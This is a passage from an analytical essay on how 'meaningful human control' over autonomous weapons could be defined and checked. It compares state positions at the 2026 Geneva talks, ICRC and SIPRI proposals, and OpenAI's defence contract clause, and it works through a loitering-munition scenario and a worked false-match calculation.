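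*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) develops this point from interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. NATO's targeting process has six phases, and member states start choosing broad sets of targets before the first phase begins. Planners choose the weapon only in the third phase, after they have drawn up a list of targets. Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. She therefore wants states to discuss autonomous targeting instead of autonomous weapons. Software that sorts drone footage and labels what it finds can affect who is put on the target list, although it is not attached to any weapon.

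Heather Roff, who helped develop the concept, agrees that critics and supporters have both misread it. She worked on it from 2014 with Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for diplomats, Roff and Moyes wrote that the particulars had been left open to encourage agreement and that somebody now had to supply them. About eight years later, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Roff says that Moyes privately called it a "political concept" meant to bring states to the negotiating table. She insists that it always referred to processes and rules that people create, never to physical control over a weapon, and complains that the standard has since turned into "sliding goal posts".

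Under Ekelhof's approach, a government could not satisfy the duty by putting somebody at a console if the target list came from software that nobody had examined. But the approach would make another kind of evasion easier, because when control is spread over hundreds of people, a government can nearly always find someone who controlled some part of the process. In the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, Lena Trabucco looks for control across the weapon's whole life cycle and asks whether a developer who sets the limits of its software already has enough control, which would mean that State Z was right.

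### Whether the same incentives lead to the same gaming

Together these complaints suggest an argument that none of the four main writers makes in full. States had reasons to choose a definition of autonomous weapons that excluded their own. Because they still have those reasons, and "control" is at least as vague as "autonomous", they will choose an interpretation of "control" that their weapons already satisfy.

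States plausibly had such reasons, although this does not prove that any particular government acted on them. Russia's definition shows how much a state can gain from a narrow one. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia defined the weapons as "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that operate without any involvement of the operator. It added that states should not single out existing highly automated systems for restrictions. A Harpy is presumably ordnance, so it would fall outside the definition however it chose its targets.

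Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) sets out China's test for an unacceptable weapon. The weapon must meet all five criteria: it is lethal, allows no human intervention, cannot be terminated, has indiscriminate effects and evolves in an uncontrolled way. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on this class would prohibit almost nothing new.

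States' reasons to escape a rule have probably become stronger. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that China's armed forces are trying to automate nearly every aspect of warfare, and Russia is using semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine. But a state's interest in escaping a rule also depends on what it would have to give up under that rule. If a human control requirement would leave guns such as the Phalanx in service, as Docherty expects, states that own them have less reason to claim that the guns are not covered, but a new reason to keep the required limits loose.

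It is less clear that "control" is the vaguer word, or that its vagueness would matter as much as sceptics suppose. The ICRC and the United States both had fairly clear definitions of an autonomous weapon. Other states objected to definitions of that kind largely because they covered too much, so vagueness was not the main obstacle. A precise account of control could meet the same resistance from any state whose weapons would fail to meet it, and the consensus rule would let that state block the text. Careful drafting therefore cannot make governments adopt a text, though it can stop them from stretching its meaning afterwards.

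The accounts of control also have more in common than their labels suggest. Ekelhof compared what the competing terms required, found many parallels, and thought that most of the disputes were over marginal points. Even Russia's submission includes limits on target types, duration and area, as well as timely intervention and deactivation, all of which the ICRC had also asked for. The accounts differ on how many of these a weapon needs and who decides.

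Russia's answers to those two questions are the best evidence for the sceptics' conclusion. In its submission, Russia says that the "specific forms and methods of human control should remain at the discretion of States". Its list of acceptable methods includes greater reliability, testing, and checks on component production, and it does not say that a weapon needs more than one of them. By that standard, a Harpy could count as under human control just because it was well made. Russia had taken the same view of discretion in a 2021 working paper, and repeated it in 2025 for weapons that use AI. China says that autonomous weapons must always remain under human control, but Mako thinks China's wording better fits a supervisor who can intervene than a person who approves each target.

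Even so, these governments act as if the wording matters. If a state could make "meaningful human control" mean whatever it liked, Russia could accept the phrase and declare that its weapons complied. Instead it told the UN that the concept has no general relation to law and only politicises the discussion. Russia's insistence on leaving the methods of control to each state's discretion suggests that it expects a duty without that clause to restrict it, though its diplomats may just dislike a campaigners' slogan.

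### What makes an open standard work

Docherty defended the phrase by pointing to other open standards in law, such as proportionality and the "reasonable" person. Crootof offers a closer comparison with international law's long-standing bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Both bans are clear at the extremes but leave room for honest disagreement in between. She thinks a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control could join them, and that states would work out what it covers through practice. Like Amoroso and Tamburrini, she thinks vagueness may even help at the start, since states agreed that everyone has a right to life without first settling whether it forbids abortion or the death penalty.

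One of Crootof's own examples shows the drawback of this approach. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already illegal because they were inherently indiscriminate. The United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a time, were not inherently unlawful. The general standard did not settle the dispute, and the campaigners got their ban from a separate 1997 treaty that named the weapon. The United States never joined that treaty.

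Proportionality works as well as it does because courts and armed forces have developed ways to apply it. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, in 2003, it asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Armed forces apply the same rule in routine staff work. The F-16 pilot's briefing contains an estimate of civilian harm, and the level of command that must authorise a strike depends partly on that estimate. Proportionality is still imprecise, but an officer who ignores it must explain departing from the procedure and may face trial.

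Much less of this exists for control, though there are some national policies. A Pentagon directive requires testing and legal review of autonomous weapons, and the Netherlands has said it requires meaningful human control when it deploys them. But in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), Masoud Zamani points out that "meaningful human control" is not a recognised military term. According to Roff, American doctrine uses "positive control" for the assurance that forces carry out their instructions and "negative control" for preventing unauthorised use. Neither term covers how much an operator must know about a target. There also seems to be no body of court decisions on how much control the user of an autonomous weapon needs.

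Even courts can leave "control" with two meanings, as they have in the law on a state's responsibility for armed groups it supports. In 1986 the International Court of Justice asked whether the state had "effective control" of the group's operations. In 1999 the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted a looser test, "overall control". Both courts did publish their reasons, and lawyers could argue against them. Zamani thinks lawyers should not apply such tests, which were made for the structure of a relationship, to individual decisions in battle. He would use meaningful human control mainly as a framework for weapon reviews and design rules.

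Kakko describes a civilian case in which an outsider could check how decisions were made. Finland's tax authority was making about 120,000 decisions a year with no official involved, and its automated system wrongly threatened some people with tax increases. Parliament's Deputy Ombudsman examined the procedure and found it unconstitutional, partly because no identifiable official was responsible for each decision. Finnish law had not settled every question about human involvement in automated decisions, but it gave somebody outside the tax office the power to inspect the procedure and rule on whether it was lawful.

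Hardly anyone has that power over weapons. States do not have to publish their weapon reviews, and Russia said in its 2024 submission that a common mandatory procedure for them is unnecessary. Mako concludes in a post on China that compliance depends mainly on states assessing themselves, with limited outside scrutiny from the ICRC, UN fact-finding missions and the International Criminal Court. States would therefore have to create most of what makes proportionality workable, and some of the most powerful states have little desire to do so.

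### Escaping a definition and stretching a duty

Even a loosely read duty would require a weapon's owner to explain an attack, whereas a definition can exclude the weapon from the treaty altogether. Suppose that states adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons using Russia's definition, and that a Harpy then dives on the radar of a civilian airport. The treaty would not apply, because its definition does not cover the munition. The owner would owe no explanation under the treaty, and critics would have to rely on the general law of war.

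Suppose instead that the treaty requires human control over every attack, and that the owner interprets this loosely, saying the crew controlled the Harpy by limiting its targets and its time in the air. The treaty still binds the owner, and because the owner has cited these limits, others can ask which signals the seeker was set to recognise and how many hours the Harpy was allowed to fly. If an investigation finds that the crew set no time limit, the owner has failed to meet the requirement even under its own interpretation.

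Governments can come under pressure over definitions too, as Britain did over the one it eventually withdrew. But a narrow definition written into a treaty would be much harder to change, because the treaty itself would exempt any weapon outside that definition. If a treaty instead sets a general duty, other states can keep challenging a loose reading of it for as long as the treaty lasts.

This advantage disappears if the treaty leaves the forms and methods of control to each state, as Russia wants. The owner could then answer every question by saying it had chosen reliability as its method, and would not have to defend anything about the attack itself. The treaty's wording therefore has to rule out at least some answers, such as factory checks alone. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026) welcomed the criteria for control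 in the latest Geneva draft, but objected that the drafters had deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable and explainable to those responsible for its use.

A vague duty also lets a state that reads "control" loosely say that its weapon meets an international standard, whereas falling outside a narrow definition would not let it claim the treaty's approval. If the state does so for years and few others object, its reading may become the accepted one. Crootof relies on state practice to make the phrase clearer, but Bode and colleagues (2023) see practice as a concern. They argue that without agreed rules, the way states use existing weapons will continue to shape the amount and quality of human control. A vague duty would leave much of that influence in place, and the states that use these weapons most would have the most practice to cite in support of their reading.

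## The case for requiring human judgement but not control of the weapon

The United States accepts that people must judge whether an attack would be lawful, but denies that the law also sets a standard of control over the weapon. This objection to a control duty differs from that of the sceptics, who doubt that states can agree on what control means. Several other governments share parts of the US view and explained why during the last session of the Geneva expert group, on 1 September 2026.

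### The American standard

The 2012 Pentagon directive that defined autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, also sets a standard for the people who use them. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires such weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must also take appropriate care and comply with the law of war.

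A commander could meet this standard by studying an area, choosing what the weapon will look for and launching it, even if nobody could reach it afterwards, because the word "judgment" does not imply a data link or an off switch. Elsewhere, the directive requires testing to show that a weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or get input from an operator.

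This policy is under revision. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell on 3 September, during the Geneva session, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress worry that the administration wants to weaken human input.

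### Why judgement

The American case starts from the fact that international humanitarian law binds people. Heather Roff, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, cites the US Law of War Manual, which says that the duties of distinction and proportionality fall on persons and not on weapons. American delegates said in Geneva that the rules on attacks require people to make judgements in good faith, using the information available at the time. On this view, an investigator should ask what the officer who launched the weapon knew and decided, which matters much more than who or what was steering it.

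"Control", by contrast, is not a term of this law. Türkiye explained this most fully in the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A customary rule needs consistent state practice and a belief among states that the law obliges them to act that way. Türkiye said that practice with autonomous weapons was still forming, so no separate rule on human control could exist yet, but it supported human control as a policy. (Speech-recognition software produced the unofficial transcripts, so the delegates' positions are more certain than their exact words.)

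Türkiye is probably right about the present law, but this is a weak argument against writing a new rule, because states negotiate treaties to create new obligations. Ireland told the same meeting that the CCW exists because general principles need elaboration when new weapons appear. Türkiye's argument also applies to judgement. The American delegate said that neither control nor judgement should be a legal standard, and described both as part of complying with IHL. The United States has a judgement standard in its own policy but does not want an international one separate from the existing rules on attacks.

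The United States also argues that automation can carry out a person's decision. Its delegate said that weapons have for decades contained automated control measures that carried out human judgements about what the law requires. The satellite-guided bomb dropped by Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, for example, hits the planners' intended target more accurately than an unguided one would. Roff shares Crootof's worry that requiring direct human involvement could mean choosing a less precise weapon that does more harm.

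But Roff also warns that the case for precision weapons is not a case for autonomous ones. A guided bomb strikes a particular building that someone has already chosen. When a commander sends a munition to look for trucks, the munition's sensors and software make part of the decision later, however precisely the munition then hits the truck.

A judgement standard is stricter than a control standard in one respect. It would rule out Kakko's person in the box, who controls each shot in the sense that nothing fires without them, but exercises hardly any judgement. Many supporters of a control duty accept this point. Egypt called judgement the anchor that gives control its meaning, and feared that a text that put control first would let a state rely on technical mechanisms alone.

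Roff went further in 2016, when she compared "appropriate human judgment" with "meaningful human control" for the Geneva delegates and concluded that they differed mostly in vocabulary. This follows if control means the processes and rules that people set up around a weapon, as she says it always has. It is less convincing if control includes being able to act after launch, which delegates were arguing about in 2026.

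### Four governments' reasons

Israel objected to the phrase "human judgment and control", whose two terms the chair had just proposed to reverse. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, its delegate said that joining the two ideas strongly suggests that people must continuously control the weapon while it operates, but admitted that other readings were possible. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement when they design the weapon, set its operating limits, plan the mission and decide to activate it.

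The disagreement went beyond wording. Ireland's rival text said outright that constant direct human control was not required, but Israel had serious concerns about that text too. Israel also opposed a clause requiring people to determine, from the expected effects, that an attack would comply with IHL, because this might require a new determination for each use. It wanted the paragraph to say only that people exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that the use of the weapon complies with IHL. The test would then be whether the result was lawful, with very little specified about what anyone has to judge or control beforehand.

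Singapore gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, when an operator probably cannot think or act fast enough to intervene usefully. A duty to keep the ability to intervene throughout the operation would be impossible to carry out, and Singapore thought it contradicted the idea of autonomy. Its delegate also wanted the text to refer to "anticipated" effects, because legality depends on what an attacker could expect and does not require perfect prediction.

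The United Kingdom treated control as a means of carrying out a judgement, namely the proportionality assessment in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Armed forces carry out that judgement through "measures of control", which may apply to the weapon, the way they use it or the surroundings they use it in. For example, an engineer might narrow the target profile, while a commander sets a time limit and another officer closes the airspace. According to the United Nations, the British delegate added the next day that such measures can operate at different points in the chain of command, so people all along it need training and instructions.

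This resembles Ekelhof's distributed control and has the same weakness. The vocabulary also varies, even within one government. In British defence doctrine, "meaningful human control" is achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, but the British delegate in Geneva preferred a text that did not put "human" before "control".

Russia's position differs from the American one more than their shared resistance suggests. Russia accepts that people must exercise both judgement and control over these weapons, but it wants each state to choose the methods. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia repeated this position a week later. On 1 September Russia also objected to making the expected effects of an attack a basic test of proper judgement, arguing that forecasts can be wrong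 and that it was unclear who would decide whether a forecast had been correct.

Russia's question about who decides is fair, but it applies equally to proportionality, which already depends on the harm an attacker expects. Britain bases its whole account of judgement on expected effects. If the duty did not refer to them, an officer could satisfy it by making any judgement at all before launch.

### Controlling the effects

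The ICRC accepts much of these governments' argument. It told the meeting that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, because users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. A crew that cannot steer a radar-hunting munition might still meet this requirement by confining it to a small area of empty desert for twenty minutes.

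If the existing rules already oblige attackers to limit the effects of an attack, it hardly matters that they do not use the word "control". This answers much of the American argument about legal terms. The ICRC says that it is not proposing a new standard.

The ICRC and the United States still disagree about which measures are always required. The ICRC considers all the measures in the draft a minimum, including limits on targets, duration and area, and the ability to deactivate the weapon in time, though the details would vary from case to case. The United States told the meeting that three measures are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It would require measures to deactivate a weapon, or to intervene while the weapon operates, only "to the extent feasible".

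Ireland's proposal concentrated on the time after launch. It would let people control a weapon directly or indirectly, but require them to keep the judgement needed to determine that its effects comply with IHL, and "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". Ireland wanted to prevent a single decision before activation from replacing human judgement indefinitely. Its delegate argued that such a decision loses value the longer the weapon operates by itself.

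Finland replied that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack. Germany liked most of the proposal but suggested dropping "throughout the operation of the system", because those words might imply constant oversight. This change would leave people with a capacity to act without specifying how long they must keep it.

Norway offered a narrower reading that meets most of these objections. Its delegate said that when the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. For example, the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires them to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Norway accepted that a decision before activation is sometimes enough.

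On this reading, the law poses little problem for Singapore's air-defence crew. They cannot stop an interception that lasts four seconds, and the law does not expect them to make a new judgement during it. But the system may stay on all night, and if the crew hear that an airliner has strayed off course, they need to be able to switch the system off before the airliner comes into range. Air defence therefore seems a good argument against requiring approval of every shot, but not against requiring some ability to intervene while the system is on.

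Pakistan thought the two sides were closer than they believed, since the American delegate had also said that people should put their judgements into effect through control. Pakistan saw the remaining difference as one between care (how a person behaves) and capacity (what a person is able to do). If care is enough, a diligent commander has met the duty whatever the weapon then does.

### A search that lasts six hours

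Suppose an army knows that enemy rocket launchers are hidden in a farming valley. At six in the morning, surveillance shows that the villagers have left. The commander estimates the likely civilian harm, sets a loitering munition to recognise that model of launcher, confines it to the valley and lets it search for six hours. At nine, fighting elsewhere closes a road, and several hundred refugees turn into the valley. The commander hears about them within minutes but cannot call off the munition, because it has no data link. At ten, it finds a launcher parked beside the refugees and attacks it.

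The commander appears to have met a standard of judgement. The decision at six o'clock was honest, careful and based on the information then available, and the munition stayed within the time and area the commander intended. The American proposal would have added measures to suspend or cancel the attack where feasible, but the munition had no link, so this was not feasible.

Under Ireland's proposal, the army was in breach by nine o'clock, because the commander could correctly judge that the attack should not go ahead but could do nothing to stop it. It would be in breach even if the munition never found a launcher. Under the ICRC's approach, compliance would depend on whether the commander could anticipate and limit the munition's effects for six hours. The commander might well have been able to do so if the search had lasted twenty minutes.

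A defender of the judgement standard can reply that the decision at six o'clock was unsound, because refugees move about in wartime and a careful commander would have allowed for this by shortening the search. That is a good reply when the movement is foreseeable, and both standards would then forbid the six-hour flight. The standards differ when a sensible commander had no reason to expect anyone. In that case the judgement standard leaves the refugees to bear the risk of whatever the commander could not foresee, while Ireland's standard requires the army to keep some way of responding to it.

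The meaning of "feasible" also matters. Whether attackers can carry out their existing duty to cancel an unlawful attack depends partly on which weapon their army bought. An army that leaves out the data link has made cancelling impossible before the war starts. If "feasible" means possible with the weapon in hand, attackers using the least controllable weapons have the lightest duty. The ICRC says a crew may have to choose another weapon if one is available, but this helps only if the army owns one.

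Keeping the capacity to intervene has military drawbacks. Türkiye pointed out that weapons may need to keep working when an enemy jams their communications. An army could set the munition to deactivate when it loses contact, as China told the group some small systems already do, but the enemy could then protect its launchers with a jammer. The army might shell the valley instead, which could be worse for anyone in it, although shells land within a minute or two, so the commander's information would at least be recent.

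Finland suggested another solution, in which the weapon's onboard software aborts the attack. If the munition could recognise a crowd and turn away, the refugees would survive. That may be enough for someone who cares only about how many civilians are killed, but it would not satisfy Ireland's wording, because no person would have given effect to a judgement.

The case is realistic. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones hit a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area selected for such an attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". When a weapon is used this way, much depends on how long the commander's information about the area stays accurate.

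### A contract that turns on the word "control"

The difference between "judgement" and "control" also matters in an American contract. In February 2026, the Pentagon penalised the AI company Anthropic for refusing to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI for classified work to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that bars the department from letting the system direct autonomous weapons on its own "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

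The clause therefore forbids something only if another rule requires human control, and such a rule is hard to find. The department's main policy on these weapons calls for appropriate levels of human judgement. The American delegates in Geneva deny that the law sets any standard of control, and they rejected the term "human control" within days of OpenAI's announcement (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). If a government lawyer read the clause as strictly as the delegates read the draft in Geneva, the clause might prohibit almost nothing.

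A court or a cooperative official might read "human control" in the clause more generously, as loose shorthand for whatever human role the department's policy requires, which is roughly how Roff understands the phrase. The clause would then oblige the department to preserve appropriate levels of human judgement, which the directive already requires. The commander in the valley would probably have met that requirement, despite no longer being able to reach the munition.

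OpenAI says that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes will not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published language and American contract law that this appears to be wrong. The published wording gives their view some support, because the sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, and only the next sentence, on testing, cites the directive of 25 January 2023. The answer could matter once the Pentagon issues its new directive. Even if OpenAI is right, though, the policy that the contract has frozen requires human judgement but not control of the weapon.

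Besides the clause, OpenAI relies on supplying its models only through the cloud, running its own safety systems and keeping cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which the contract does not cover. Cloud-only supply is an obstacle for a munition without a data link, but less of an obstacle for a drone that takes its targets from a distant computer, like the one Article 36 described in 2017. OpenAI's own monitoring would have to catch that use.

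The company also lists a "red line" against any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and this red line doesn't depend on what law or policy requires. If the contract had repeated it, nobody would need to ask whether the Pentagon's policy requires control or only judgement, but the two sides would still have to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

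## Whether human control can be spelled out and checked

The group Article 36 called "meaningful human control" a placeholder. It and other groups have tried to replace the term with requirements that a commander could follow and somebody else could check. Their lists overlap a good deal, but the requirements apply to different people at different times. An engineer can meet some of them years before an attack, while others apply to the officer who launches the weapon or to whoever is watching while it searches for targets.

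### What the user has to know

Article 36 (2016) listed four elements of human control in a paper for that April's meeting in Geneva. The first is predictable, reliable and transparent technology, which is mainly a requirement for designers. The second is accurate information for the people who plan and decide on an attack. They need to know what result the commander wants, what the weapon will treat as a target, how it applies force and who else is in the area. The third is a timely decision by a person to activate the weapon, and a way to intervene later if it will operate for long. The fourth is accountability, which extends beyond the commander to the people who produce and maintain the weapon and supply the information.

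Article 36 said most about the second element. It argued that in any given environment, a larger area or a longer search reduces control because the commander can foresee less of what the weapon will meet. People and vehicles come and go, and the commander's own aims may change. Areas can be compared this way only if they are similarly complex, since a large stretch of sea can be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

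Because these elements apply to each attack, their effect depends heavily on where one attack ends and the next begins. Article 36 feared that armies would use the word "attack" for longer and wider operations, until a legal judgement about "the attack" involved very little assessment of any one strike. It therefore wanted a new human judgement before each attack.

The ICRC divides an operation differently in its position paper. It counts each occasion on which a weapon selects and engages something as a separate attack, but treats all the attacks as starting when the weapon is activated, so that the user can judge them all in advance. If a weapon can carry out six separate attacks, its user must make six decisions under Article 36's rule and one very demanding decision under the ICRC's.

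In 2017, Article 36 published questions for weapon reviewers that follow the same four elements. Some answers affect others, so a weapon with a broad target profile might need a smaller area and a shorter search than one with a narrow profile. Article 36 acknowledged that the questions cannot be used to draw a clear line between enough control and too little. For example, a reviewer could learn from them that the area should be smaller, but could not work out what size would be small enough.

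### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

In a joint report, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC examine who should exercise control, over what, when and how (SIPRI, 2020). They conclude that the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack must control the weapon's use in that attack and its consequences. Designers and planners must make this possible, but their earlier work cannot replace measures at the point of use. This contradicts the view of Crootof's imaginary State Z that the original programming was control enough, and it limits how far a government could rely on Ekelhof's distributed control.

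SIPRI and the ICRC reduced the requirement to two parts. Users must be reasonably certain what effects the weapon will have in the place where they use it, and they must exercise judgement and intent, which requires real influence over how it functions. They can achieve this with three kinds of measure:

- limits on the weapon, such as the types of target, the area, the duration and a fail-safe that switches it off outside those bounds
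- limits on the setting, such as fences, warning signs, and exclusion zones for civilian ships and aircraft
- interaction between person and machine, which includes supervising the weapon, vetoing a strike and deactivating it.

Most situations need all three, though one can partly make up for another. If an enemy is likely to jam the data link, supervision becomes unreliable, and the army should set tighter limits on targets and time. SIPRI and the ICRC thought this substitution would probably fail when the targets are people, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment, so somebody would have to supervise the weapon closely or control it directly.

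Limits on area also have less effect than they may appear to. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) told delegates in Geneva that confining a weapon to a "box" may reduce the harm it does there but does not make the system itself more predictable. For example, a bad seeker is no more accurate in a small area, though it has fewer things to hit. This is compatible with Article 36's point about area, which concerned how well a commander can foresee the results.

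SIPRI and the ICRC tested their measures for human control on fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and found no combination that suited every scenario. They concluded that writing detailed technical criteria for control might be "difficult, and perhaps counterproductive". They preferred rules on types of weapon, circumstances of use, and supervision.

By December 2025 the ICRC wanted a treaty to spell out more of this. Permitted weapons would attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks and military radars, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The treaty would also limit the duration, area and number of engagements. Users would have to be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon as far as feasible, and a weapon that did not allow this would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself. In August 2026 the ICRC used its *Working Paper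 Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to ask states to restore the limit to objectives by nature, which had been in an earlier Geneva draft.

None of these proposals sets a limit on hours, square kilometres or engagements. Weapons treaties do sometimes set numerical limits. As the ICRC points out, the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a munition if, among other conditions, it contains fewer than ten submunitions and each one is designed to detect and engage a single target object. Anyone can check the number of submunitions by opening the casing. A treaty could similarly cap search times, but a cap long enough for the weapon to be useful on the open sea would be far too long in a town.

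### Which decisions a person has to make

The British roboticist Noel Sharkey took a different approach and ranked weapons by how the work of targeting is split between people and software. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, slightly adapt his five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
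3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks according to goals that people set beforehand, and nobody takes any further part.

Amoroso and Tamburrini then propose "if-then" rules for choosing a level. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of control. The default is a high degree of human control, at level 1 or 2, but states might agree on exceptions. For example, level 4 could be enough for a system such as Iron Dome. Level 3 could be enough if planners had already chosen the target and the operator only had to confirm that nothing relevant had changed, or if the weapon was used on the high seas or in a desert without civilians. If a weapon loiters, learns or moves in a swarm,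 that is a reason for stricter human control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control, except when the limits of space and time are so tight that the user in effect chooses the target. If a pilot fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks, the missiles may divide the tanks among themselves, but the pilot has chosen what to destroy. The British Brimstone missile is a harder case. In one mode it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has drawn. It cannot loiter, so the operator must already believe there are targets in the box. They still conclude, cautiously, that the missile selects the targets.

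They add that an early Brimstone, which had only this autonomous mode, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a modification that let a person select the target by laser. At least one air force therefore found that it needed more control than its missile allowed. But rules of engagement are often stricter than the law, so the episode does not show that the original missile was unlawful.

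The levels give a firmer answer than SIPRI's three kinds of measure, and sometimes a different one. Suppose a crew sends a Harpy with a self-destruct timer to search an empty desert for military radars. This could probably meet the ICRC's limits if the crew kept the search short and the area small, and had no feasible way to supervise the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid it because nobody approves the target, unless the limits were tight enough that the crew had effectively chosen the target itself. Their rule is easier to apply because it depends on whether a person took a particular step. The ICRC's approach fits the risk better because requiring a person's approval does little to protect civilians in an empty desert.

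However, a level does not show how well a person performs the step. SIPRI warned that if people rubber-stamp the software's choices at level 2 or 3, the weapon is in effect an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore add requirements for design and training. The operator should be able to understand what the machine has detected and get an explanation of why it proposes a target.

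SIPRI also cites one of the few numerical rules for supervision, from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke. It calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer overall. A drone with one payload would need three people, and a swarm of fifty such drones would need 101. An army that wanted a swarm to save personnel would be unlikely to accept this rule.

### Responding to reasons

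Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two more general conditions in 2018. The first, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, "tracing", requires that its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. Tracking has to hold for as long as the weapon operates. A designer, commander or operator can satisfy tracing well before an attack.

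Kakko's person in the box fails the tracing condition because, although every strike leads back to somebody who pressed a button, that person did not understand what they were approving. Tracking explains how people can control a machine without steering it. If a munition recognises refugees and turns away, as Finland suggested, it is responding to its commander's reasons for sparing them, although nobody intervened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could count that as control, but some governments would not. Ireland's text, for example, required people to keep the capacity to act on their own judgement.

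These conditions are the hardest to test. A seeker responds to shapes and heat, which are only proxies for a commander's reasons, so a reviewer would have to find the cases where the seeker's response doesn't match those reasons. *Human-controllable AI*, a 2025 survey of work on control over AI in general, shows the same difficulty. It first describes meaningful human control as a set of "operational and implementable core elements", then says the concept functions more as a philosophy of control than as a specific theory.

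### A munition that mistakes one vehicle in a hundred

The limits on area and time are the easiest to put into numbers. In an example with invented figures, a munition spends six hours searching 100 square kilometres for truck-mounted rocket launchers. Forty civilian vehicles an hour pass through the area, and the software mistakes 1 per cent of them for launchers. Over six hours, 240 civilian vehicles pass through, so the expected number of false matches is 240 × 0.01, or 2.4.

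The commander then cuts the search to 10 square kilometres and 30 minutes. If traffic falls in proportion to the area, four civilian vehicles an hour pass through. The munition scans two vehicles in the 30 minutes, and the expected number of false matches is 0.02.

| Search (invented figures) | Civilian vehicles seen | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² for 6 hours | 240 | 2.4 | 91% |
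| 10 km² for 30 minutes, traffic in proportion to area | 2 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 km² for 30 minutes, all the traffic on one road through it | 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10 km² for 30 minutes, plus a convoy of 200 refugee vehicles | 202 | 2.02 | 87% |

The calculation assumes that the munition inspects every vehicle once, that each civilian vehicle has the same independent chance of a false match, and that the munition keeps searching after a match. A munition with a single warhead can strike only once, so the last column is more relevant to it, though that column also assumes the munition does not find a real launcher first. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because if a common local farm truck looks like a launcher, the software may mistake nearly all such trucks for launchers.

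The third and fourth rows show how much depends on the traffic. Vehicles follow roads, so as many can pass through a small area that includes the main road as through a large one. With the refugee convoy, a half-hour search is almost as dangerous as the original six-hour one. The commander can set the area and the time exactly, but has to judge whether the estimate of who will be there still holds.

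The shorter search covers one-tenth of the area for one-twelfth of the time, so if launchers are spread evenly, the expected number of real launchers found falls by a factor of 120, as does the expected number of false matches. An army that launched 120 short searches to cover the same area and hours would again expect 2.4 false matches in total, but somebody would have 120 opportunities to look at fresh information and decide not to launch.

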